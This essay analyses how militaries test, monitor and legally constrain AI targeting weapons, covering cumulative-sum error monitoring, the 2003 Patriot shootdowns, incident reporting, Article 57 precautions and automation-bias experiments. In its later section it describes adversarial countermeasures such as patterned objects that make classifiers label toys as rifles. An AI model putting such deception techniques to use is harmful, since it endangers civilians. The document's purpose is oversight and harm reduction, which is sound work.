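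Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department cannot evaluate models at this pace. Hegseth cut the staff of the operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to oversee it, but the department had set up none of them by August 2026, although all three deadlines had passed. Kane and Chaudhry also claim that NSPM-11 requires new models to be deployed within a month. The White House's public text has no such deadline and gives agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures for "rapid onboarding".

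A rough calculation supports their concern about capacity. If eight suppliers each release a new model every three months, one arrives about every 11 days. Giving each model a 20-day red-team exercise would keep nearly two teams busy all year, not counting the time needed to fix faults and repeat tests.

Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security accreditation, which checks whether software endangers the network that hosts it. They would keep a separate, independent test of whether a model does what its supplier claims, and would repeat adversarial tests with each new version. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, but this proposal would also get new models onto military networks sooner. Testing the two separately makes sense because a model can be harmless to a network and still rank the wrong building as a target. Gallego raised a similar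 concern about weapons in June, when he asked Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks if its rewrite of Directive 3000.09 shortened testing.

### Ukraine and the cost of waiting

Supporters of faster updates often point to Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth complained in September 2026 that the Pentagon's procedures cannot keep up with changes in warfare. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. Ukrainian developers often revise drone software within weeks as Russian jamming changes, although there seems to be no reliable public count of the updates. A three-month test could easily finish after the jamming had changed again.

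AI coding tools can make updates faster to write, but US rules treat the code they produce as unverified. Since September 2026, a person has had to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk.

Slow patching also leaves systems with known faults in use. Kane and Chaudhry write that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and concede that a frequently updated model is often obsolete before it is authorised. ExecutiveGov reports that the US counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.

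The memorandum bans repeated safety reviews of the same "system, configuration and use case", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A retrained model should count as a new configuration, because otherwise the ban would let an old safety review cover software that the reviewers never saw. Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

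An invented example shows when a quick release is justified. Suppose the munition wrongly selects 5 per cent of the ambulances it encounters, an update should cut this to 1 per cent, and the army's munitions encounter 100 ambulances a week. Waiting eight weeks for full tests would lead to 32 avoidable errors. But the update has a one-in-ten chance of containing a hidden fault that would raise the rate to 20 per cent and that full tests would catch. Releasing the update immediately would then cause an average of 1.9 extra errors a week until the army noticed the fault. The quick release does less harm on average if the army would notice the fault within 16 weeks.

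While the tests continue, the army can reduce the harm further by keeping the munition away from places where ambulances are likely. It could also give the update to a few units first. Two versions would then be in use, so commanders would need to know which one their troops had.

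## Monitoring weapons after fielding

An army that releases an update before full tests have finished relies on monitoring to catch the faults those tests would have found. Monitoring also has to detect changes unrelated to updates, such as the first snow, a new decoy or a dirty lens. It requires a record of each engagement, a way to send that record back from the field and someone to judge the outcome. It also requires a statistic to track, an alarm threshold and someone with authority to restrict the weapon.

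The US and British directives both require monitoring but let each programme choose the statistic and the threshold. A 2021 Pentagon memo encourages "real-time monitoring", according to KJZZ, though some project officials did not know whether their projects would have any.

### Recording an engagement

For a loitering munition, a useful record has five parts:

- **Inputs:** the images and other sensor data the model used, with the time, place and weather.
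- **Version:** the exact software and model, and the mode in which the munition was flying.
- **Confidence:** the score for the chosen target and for any objects the model rejected.
- **Operator action:** whether a person approved the target, rejected it or had no chance to intervene, and how long the decision took.
- **Outcome:** what the munition hit, or would have hit if nobody had stopped it.

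The operator's action belongs in the record because an operator who rejects the model's wrong targets can hide a fault in the model. Suppose the model picks 100 targets, five of them wrong, and the operator rejects four of the five. A list of the 96 strikes would show only one of the model's five errors.

Engineers have to plan for these records early. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook says that the instruments needed to assess an AI system will probably have to be built into it, and that testers should help specify them early in development. It also advises programmes to keep funding test teams and equipment that they might cut once an ordinary weapon was in service, though a programme short of money could easily ignore this advice.

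Getting the data back is harder. Ten minutes of video at 5 megabits per second fills 375 megabytes, which would take almost 17 hours to send over a weak link of 50 kilobits per second. A summary with the software version, the scores and one small image might fill 20 kilobytes and take about three seconds. A single-use munition could send this summary just before impact, while a reusable drone could store the full video and deliver it after landing. Some commanders will forbid even the short message, because an enemy can locate a transmitter.

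Links also fail without enemy interference. During a ten-day US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, servers overheated and drones lost contact with their operators behind ridges, according to *WSJ* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Jamming, bad weather and rough ground can both make a model less reliable and stop its records from arriving. Monitoring staff should therefore count a missing record as an unknown outcome, never as a success, and investigate if the share of missing records rises.

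### Judging outcomes and restricting the weapon

The operator who approved a strike usually learns the outcome first but has an interest in calling it a success. Intelligence analysts with later images have less stake in the result. They should label the object before they see the model's answer, because otherwise they may just agree with it. Their choices should include "unknown" so that they don't have to guess.

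Any operator should be able to stop using a weapon that behaves dangerously. A local commander could then ban it from certain areas, and the office responsible for it could withdraw a software version from every unit. Returning the weapon to service should take a more senior decision, since a unit that is short of munitions will want it back quickly. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a list of proposed practices for governments, recommends settling in advance what tactical units may do when a fielded model needs an update. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

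### A cumulative-sum test

Suppose officials have approved the munition with a misidentification rate of 2 per cent and want to know if the rate rises to 5 per cent. Checking the rate once a month is a poor method. With 100 confirmed outcomes a month, a munition that still had a 2 per cent rate would produce five or more errors in about one month in 20. An officer who restricted the munition after every such month would sometimes do so when its error rate had not risen.

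A cumulative-sum test combines the evidence over time. The sum starts at zero, and each confirmed outcome changes it by an amount that depends on how much better a 5 per cent rate explains that outcome than a 2 per cent rate does:

- a confirmed error adds ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.916
- a confirmed success adds ln(0.95/0.98) = −0.031

The sum never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches 4. An error raises the sum by much more than a success lowers it, because errors are rare at both rates. If the sum starts at zero, five errors set off the alarm when there are no more than 18 successes among them. If the errors are further apart, the successes between them bring the sum back down.

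At a 2 per cent error rate, the sum falls by an average of 0.012 per outcome, so it stays near zero most of the time. At 5 per cent it rises by an average of 0.0163, and dividing 4 by 0.0163 suggests that detection takes roughly 250 confirmed outcomes. The average is about 200 after allowing for the floor at zero, which stops a run of successes from pushing the sum negative and offsetting later errors. A larger jump, to 20 per cent, would take only about 28 confirmed outcomes to detect.

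The threshold of 4 is a compromise between speed and false alarms. The table gives approximate averages.

| Alarm threshold | Confirmed outcomes needed to detect a 5% rate | Confirmed outcomes between false alarms at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 205 | 5,800 |
| 5 | 265 | 16,000 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about eight times rarer but slows detection by about 80 per cent, which allows more errors before anyone acts. Where mistakes could kill many civilians, a lower threshold makes sense. For an interceptor that protects a base, a false alarm could leave people undefended, so a higher threshold may be better.

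Keeping more separate sums also produces more false alarms. With 100 confirmed outcomes a month and a threshold of 4, one sum gives a false alarm about every five years. If the army keeps 20 sums for different regions and software versions, each with 100 outcomes a month, it will get a false alarm about every three months. The army could have analysts examine the recent errors when a sum reaches 3, and have the commander restrict the munition when it reaches 4 until the analysts can explain the errors.

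### When nobody knows what the weapon hit

These figures count confirmed outcomes, and armies often cannot confirm what they have hit. The target may be behind enemy lines, smoke may hide it, or the enemy may tow the wreck away. If the army can confirm only one engagement in ten, detecting the change takes about 2,000 engagements on average, or 2,500 by the simple estimate. Over 2,000 engagements, a munition with a 5 per cent error rate makes about 100 errors, compared with 40 at the approved rate. The main obstacle to monitoring is therefore missing ground truth (reliable knowledge of what each target really was), and better statistical methods cannot make up for it.

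The confirmed engagements may also be unrepresentative. Suppose analysts confirm successes twice as often as errors, perhaps because a burning tank is easy to recognise and units are slow to send in pictures of their mistakes. A true error rate of 5 per cent would appear as 2.6 per cent among confirmed engagements. The sum rises on average only if that rate is above about 3.3 per cent, so it would tend to fall, and the alarm might not sound for a very long time. The opposite bias is possible, because journalists and relief agencies are more likely to document a strike on an ambulance than one on a tank.

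One substitute is to measure changes in the inputs, which requires no knowledge of the outcome. A common measure, the population stability index, sorts images into groups and compares the share in each group during testing (t) with the share in the field (f):

index = sum over all groups of (f − t) × ln(f/t)

If 10 per cent of the test images showed snow and 40 per cent of the field images do, the index is 0.3 × ln(4) + (−0.3) × ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.54. Lenders, who use the index to check credit-scoring models, often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. No such convention exists for weapons, and the index does not show whether the model performs well in snow. It also does not detect a decoy that looks like an ordinary tank. An input shift is a reason to run new tests or check that the munition is still within its tested envelope, but it does not prove that the munition has become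 less accurate.

Confidence scores are also easy to monitor, but they can mislead, as they did in the 2021 Air Force experiment. A fall in the average score deserves attention, but a steady average does not mean the system is working well.

The Department of Defense's guidebook lists two ways to test a model without ground truth. In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, slightly darkening a picture of a truck should not make the model label it a tank. In differential testing, they compare how different models respond to the same input. Testers can use both methods on recordings from the field. But these tests can miss errors, because a model can be consistently wrong and two models trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake.

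Test targets let an army check a weapon's identifications directly, because it already knows what each target is. It could place vehicles and mock ambulances on its own side of the front and regularly fly munitions without warheads over them. With 60 such flights a month, the cumulative-sum test would detect a rise to 5 per cent in three to four months. This method works well for detecting problems caused by worn sensors, changes in the weather and bad updates, but less well for new enemy disguises unless troops can capture or copy them.

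Sampled human review is the best check on the selection problem. Staff choose recordings at random, including ones from cancelled attacks, and several people label each one because a single reviewer is not accurate enough. A reviewer who was right 84 per cent of the time, like the people in the Pentagon's Maven data, and whose mistakes were independent of the model's would disagree with the model in about 17 per cent of cases if its error rate was 2 per cent. If the error rate rose to 5 per cent, disagreement would rise only to about 19 per cent, so the reviewer's own mistakes would almost hide the change. Other sources, such as radar, intercepted messages or inspections on the ground, also help.

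An army should combine these substitutes because they fail in different ways. Input measures can run continuously and help decide which conditions the test flights should cover, while random reviews can catch errors that the other two miss.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Tests and exercises can reveal a fault years before it causes deaths. Software in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system classifies objects in the air, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and the British Tornado, killing three aircrew.

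The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the software's criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault unknown to the pilots. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew followed their rules when they fired, in what a US inquiry called "perceived self-defense".

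The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the military's main friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly in the war. The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by an Army engineering psychologist, reports that operational tests had also shown that Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and crew training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested that assumption.

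The tests had not shown how the faults, the crews and the setting would combine. Patriot's procedures suited heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But in Iraq, Patriot units faced only nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. A fault that occurs once in a million sightings could easily go undetected in a test with several thousand and still kill somebody in the war.

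Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, two of them (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. As a share of all friendly flights, the rate is about one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, but the first is a better guide to whether a crew should trust the software when it recommends firing. A cumulative-sum test with the weights above would not have raised an alarm, because the two errors together add only about 1.8. Monitoring therefore needs a separate rule that any single strike on friendly forces or protected people triggers an immediate investigation.

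The Defense Science Board noted that investigators also often had too little data to establish the exact causes. Published accounts differ on how long the crew that fired on the Tornado had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. These figures may refer to different intervals, but a time-stamped record of what the crew saw and did would settle the question.

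The first attempt at a fix contributed to the second shooting. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. Radar interference then created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the units were in automatic mode and one fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. A restriction that an army imposes after an incident changes the system, so the army should test it with a crew before relying on it.

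The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented another such mistake but, in Hawley's view, effectively made Patriot unusable, because crews often have too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. The restriction did no harm only because no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the friend-or-foe system, sharing more data between air-defence systems and giving operators more control. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the software's classifications.

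Similar errors were still too frequent when the Army tested new software meant to correct the problems. According to Hawley, the request to release that software mostly left out the human performance problems seen in the test. He reported in 2017 that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Army had good evidence both before and after the war, but no rule required anyone to act on it. The most direct remedy is to agree on a threshold in advance and name an official who must respond when it is crossed.

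### Failures in recent trials

Recent accidents with uncrewed systems mostly involve navigation, communications or hardware rather than target recognition. They can still help determine what a monitoring record should contain, because a weapon that loses track of its position or loses its communications link may also attack the wrong target.

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat struck it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters, which obtained video. The boats came from two companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat appeared to continue on course afterwards. In a separate Navy test weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat was thrown into the water.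 TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) also mentions communication failures and human error, so investigators would need the operators' commands and the messages between the two companies' systems as well as the boats' own records.

The V-BAT, a surveillance drone made by Shield AI, crashed more than 50 times in 18 months, according to Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). Its propeller partly severed a US Navy official's fingers during a test and, in May 2026, severed two of a Romanian Navy official's fingers during training. Shield AI attributes the May accident to a breach of safety procedures, says that "operational mishaps are common" for such a drone, and points to 18,000 flight hours since 2019. Even if all those hours fell within the 18 months, the drone would have crashed at least once every 360 hours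 on average. The true rate must be higher, but calculating it requires the hours flown in that period. Reuters also describes a whistleblower's unproven allegation that the company obscured technical flaws to help win military sales, which illustrates why a buyer should not depend on the manufacturer for accident data.

Some trials have exposed a system's limits before troops depended on it. In July 2026, the US Army tested software that lets small Bumblebee drones detect and ram other drones. Operators and officials saw progress but thought the software needed more work before production, according to Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do*. Testing succeeds when it leads officials to hold back an unfinished system, but the results should still go into a shared record so that testers can compare later versions with them.

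### An incident and near-miss repository

Civil aviation offers a good model for such a record. NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could penalise them. NASA removes the names and looks for patterns. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

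Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and the people involved can still explain what happened. Hawley cites anecdotal reports of close calls between Patriot units and friendly aircraft as early as the 1991 Gulf War. If somebody had collected and investigated these reports, the Army would have had 12 years to find out whether the close calls shared a cause.

A unit would have to report every strike on a wrong target to a military repository, which would also receive the weapon's record automatically. Operators could also confidentially report near misses, such as a munition that locked on to an ambulance before someone called it off. Each report would state the software version, the mode, the conditions, the confidence score and what the operator did. Protection from punishment should cover honest mistakes but not suspected war crimes, which need a separate investigation.

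Like red-team findings, the reports should go to an office outside the weapon's programme, and also outside the unit's chain of command. Its staff would first warn other units using the same software version about any dangerous fault, then group similar cases. Suppose three brigades each report that a munition nearly attacked an ambulance partly covered by netting. Each brigade might dismiss its case as a fluke, but the office would see three cases on the same software version and could order a test. Engineers would add the scene to the regression tests, and the red team would try variations of it.

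The repository also needs data on how often units use each weapon, because ten reports from 100 flights are more worrying than 20 from 10,000. Even with those data, voluntary reports cannot give a reliable error rate, since a rise in reports may only mean that crews have begun to trust the reporting system. The reports are mainly useful for finding faults, while sampled review and test flights are better for estimating how common the faults are.

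Secrecy makes a reporting system harder to design for AI weapons than for aviation, where NASA can publish reports. Full reports would reveal the weapons' weaknesses, so they would have to be classified, while operators would get short warnings and the public would get yearly totals. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* suggests that governments also settle which incidents require an investigation, whether investigators from outside the country may take part, and how much to disclose. The weapon could store its records in a form that reveals any later alteration, so that outsiders can rely on them.

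Civil databases are no substitute for military incident records. The AI Incident Database includes a press report on the Tornado, and OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) covers the boat accidents. The OECD entry is machine-written. It attributes both the collision and the support boat's capsizing to AI-related malfunctions and omits the role of human error that the trade press reported. Outsiders who have only news articles cannot do much better. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's defence bill would create an official repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The military would have the software versions and sensor data that press reports lack.

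## Precautions for commanders and operators

Incident reports help engineers correct the next version of a weapon, but an officer planning an attack has to decide whether to use the version the unit already has. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977) sets out the officer's duties in making this decision.

People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The treaty does not limit this last duty to planners, so it also applies to an operator watching the weapon's camera. The US Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions.

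Many states have declared that a precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a legal reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, adds that a higher risk to civilians requires more care.

Article 57 does not mention test results. But if an army's own tests show that a loitering munition mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles in snow, a commander could hardly argue that checking the result was not feasible, since it takes minutes. The difficulty is getting the result to the commander. *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a lecture by Kwik (2026), traces legal problems under international humanitarian law (IHL, also called the law of armed conflict) along the chain from developer to operator. Developers often lack legal expertise and struggle to turn abstract principles into specifications,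 and a system's performance depends on the context in which troops use it.

### Turning the duties into rules

The rules in this table are proposals, and no treaty contains them in this form.

| Duty in Article 57 | Possible rule for an AI weapon | What testers would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | A second source confirms the target before a strike | The sensors and data on which the model depends |
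| Verify the target | Staff check for known countermeasures in the area | The disguises and decoys that fool this software version |
| Choose means that reduce harm | No use outside the tested envelope unless a named authority approves it | A short statement of the envelope for each version |
| Choose means that reduce harm | Limits on area, duration and type of target | Error rates for each type of object |
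| Cancel or suspend | Units stop using the weapon after an unexplained error | A definition of such an error and a contact who can investigate it |

Directive 3000.09 ties use to testing, and JSP 936 requires suspension, but neither gives units a checklist based on the conditions in which a system was tested. An article on The Cove offers five draft procedures for Australian units because formal doctrine does not yet include them.

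Whether the rule on the envelope works depends on who the named authority is. The rule adds only paperwork if the officer who wants the weapon can also approve its use, and units under fire will ignore it if approval has to come from the capital. A commander one or two levels up is a reasonable choice, provided that an unanswered request counts as refused.

Requiring a second source to confirm a target is easy when an operator picks the target. With an autonomous munition, nobody knows at launch which vehicle it will attack, so the second source has to confirm facts about the area instead. For example, reconnaissance drone footage might show armoured vehicles there and no civilian traffic in the past half hour. The source must also be independent, because a satellite image labelled by the same model may repeat the munition's mistake.

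Limiting the search area helps because the expected number of errors rises with the number of civilian objects the munition encounters. If the munition attacks 1 per cent of the ambulances it detects, a search area with two ambulances gives an expected 0.02 wrongful attacks, and one with 50 gives 0.5. A time limit helps because the reconnaissance becomes less reliable as vehicles move.

### A request from a snowy town

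Suppose the munition completed 299 trials in clear desert weather without attacking an ambulance. A battalion now wants to use it against armoured vehicles in a snowy town. All the figures in this example are invented.

The battalion's request states the target type, the area, the time, the software version and the civilians likely to be present. Staff compare these details with the conditions in which the weapon was tested and find two mismatches, the snow and the town. The desert trials established an error rate below 1 per cent in deserts but no upper limit for this town, so the battalion commander cannot approve the request and sends it to the division. The division needs someone who can interpret test results. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes data and evaluation support teams at the US military's combatant commands, and such a team could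 do this.

The division first looks for another weapon. If an observer could direct a guided shell at the same vehicles with less risk to civilians, the shell is the better choice under Article 57, so the division refuses the request.

If there is no good alternative and the attack can wait two days, the division can order a quick trial. Crews fly munitions without warheads over a snow-covered village behind their own lines, moving vehicles and mock ambulances between flights. After 59 independent trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate for ambulances is 5 per cent. That is too high for a search of the whole town, because if the munition encounters four ambulances there, the chance that it attacks at least one could be as high as 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent.

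The division therefore refuses to let the munition search the town but approves a narrower attack. The munition may search one road, which reconnaissance shows to be free of civilian traffic, for 20 minutes. An operator must approve each target, and the munition must abort if it loses the link. The approval covers one software version and expires after three days or at the first unexplained error. If operators in the trial caught four in five of the model's mistakes, the 5 per cent error rate would fall to 1 per cent. Even if all four ambulances strayed onto the road, the chance of a wrongful attack would then be about 4 per cent.

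If the enemy is two hours away, there is no time for a trial, but the division can still impose the other conditions. These are useful because most of them do not depend on the untested model. For example, closing a road protects ambulances even if the model performs badly in snow.

The division should send the results back to the weapon's programme, which may then be able to extend the envelope. The Asser Institute's *‘Iterative assessment’* (2025) describes a similar proposal by Kwik for reducing civilian harm across successive deployments of a military AI system.

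### The precedent of collateral-damage estimation

Armed forces already turn test data into rules for commanders when they estimate the damage from explosives. US planners use a method with five levels of analysis. Weapons tests, combat observations and computer models give each combination of warhead and fuse a hazard radius. Staff draw a circle with that radius around the aim point and look for homes, hospitals and other protected places inside it. If they find any, they try a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another angle of attack. If civilian casualties still seem likely, they estimate the number, and a more senior commander may have to decide.

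A commander can use collateral damage tables without understanding blast physics, and the more harm the staff expect from a strike, the higher the level of command that must decide on it. An AI weapon could have a similar table that lists error limits by terrain, weather and type of object, with each band of error assigned to a level of command.

The existing method is not enough by itself, because it estimates who might be hurt if the weapon strikes a known aim point. With an autonomous munition, the main uncertainty is which target it will select. Separate US procedures cover the choice of target, and *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page instruction on identifying and approving targets. A table of identification errors would also need an expiry date because a model's error rate, unlike a warhead's blast, can change whenever the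 enemy adopts a new disguise or the model is updated.

### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces choose what to attack. It did not publish the revision, and the newest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the revised text, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages are about the future and do not authorise any weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which may be accurate for current practice but does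 not cover the future the chapter describes.

The doctrine warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It proposes using AI to compare data from several platforms, which could provide a second source if the platforms are independent. Some targeting experts suggest automatic checks against public maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. The doctrine's new material on reducing civilian harm came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether the text reflects lessons from that war.

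The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that involve AI but does not supply them. Bloomberg's account also mentions no rule that ties a weapon's use to the conditions of its tests. Without such a rule, a warning about over-reliance is hard to follow, because an officer who does not know how often the system is wrong cannot judge how far to rely on it. The overdue update of Directive 3000.09 could fill the gap.

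### Whether people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Either can lead to civilian deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

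*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest experimental study with military participants. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

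These results show how willing people were to approve a strike, not whether they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Participants also knew they were in a study. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the paper on reports that operators in Gaza approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably wrong and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the danger came more from the rules commanders set than from the operators' psychology.

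In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

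The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is less reliable because the number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so it may include cases in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

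The most useful result for commanders is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested for the conditions, but in 4.6 per cent when told it was still undergoing tests. The public responded almost identically to the two descriptions. Cadets therefore seem to take test evidence into account, which supports giving it to them. But the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Users could similarly trust a munition too much in a snowy town because they had heard it was thoroughly tested in the desert.

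Results vary across other experiments, so no single figure for automation bias will apply to every weapon. The Houston Herald describes one experiment, apparently with civilian participants, in which people reversed about 58 per cent of their target identifications when an AI disagreed. Simulations of lethal decisions reported by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people sometimes give an AI's data no weight.

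The order of events may explain some of the variation. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using targeting software often sees the machine's label first. If committing first protects operators, the West Point result understates the danger in ordinary use, and it would be sensible to have operators record their own identification before the model's label appears. The Israeli result also supports showing operators the data behind a recommendation. Both precautions take time, so an army should test them with its own operators at realistic speed.

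### Countermeasures and the duty to suspend

An enemy can deceive the model as well as the operator. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Kwik asks who is responsible for protecting civilians when this happens. Kwik's shorter article for the Lieber Institute, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), describes a hypothetical case in which an occupying army's AI sentry guns shoot dozens of villagers carrying toy turtles from the market. The enemy has printed a pattern on the toys that makes the guns' software classify them as rifles. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made such a turtle in 2017, and Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty.

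Kwik's answer depends on what the enemy intended or could foresee. Handing out the turtles is itself an unlawful attack on civilians, because the enemy wanted the guns to shoot them. A pattern that only hides soldiers from the guns would not normally be an attack. A countermeasure that makes the guns fire wildly is harder to judge when the enemy does not aim at civilians but can foresee that some will die. Under the Oslo Manual, a non-binding expert text of 2020, the weapon's owner still has the attacker's duties in that case. Kwik would also give those duties to the enemy, because the owner often cannot detect such a countermeasure until it has worked.

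In all of these cases, the army that owns the sentry guns must still monitor them, intervene when civilians are in danger and make the guns resilient, because one side's breach of the law does not release the other. Kwik limits the army's responsibility to countermeasures that it could foresee and identify. Commanders may trust their military's positive review of a weapon, but they must stay alert to signs in the field that an enemy has compromised it.

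Red-team reports have legal weight because once a team has fooled the munition with a certain kind of netting, the army can hardly call that netting unforeseeable. This could tempt an army not to look for weaknesses, but Kwik considers a reckless review easier to condemn than a failure to find a sophisticated hidden fault. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*, he is helping to draft a manual on international law and AI in warfare, a project due to run until 2027. His views are not law, but the manual may show how many other experts agree with him.

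An enemy can exploit a duty to suspend a weapon after an unexplained error. If one such error grounds every munition, the enemy needs to cause only one. Kwik describes countermeasures whose only purpose is to cause random errors, so that the owner loses faith in the weapon and withdraws it. In the turtle story, the army retires all its sentry guns and learns the cause only weeks later.

Narrow suspensions reduce this risk. A unit could stop autonomous use of one software version in one area, have an operator choose each target instead, and send the recording to analysts the same day. Commanders also need another weapon ready, or they will be reluctant to suspend this one. A broader suspension makes sense if the error killed civilians or analysts find the same fault elsewhere.

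### What is feasible under time pressure

Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, so a commander who has only ten seconds does not have to consult a second source. Critics fear that AI will make this exception the norm. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, warns that human judgement becomes procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. The pace of targeting in the Iran war gives this concern some support. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped US forces identify and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) puts the number of targets struck in the war at more than 13,000.

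*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a more hopeful possibility, in which software handles the technical details and people spend more of their time making sure that attacks are lawful. That will happen only if commanders use the saved time for these checks instead of for more strikes.

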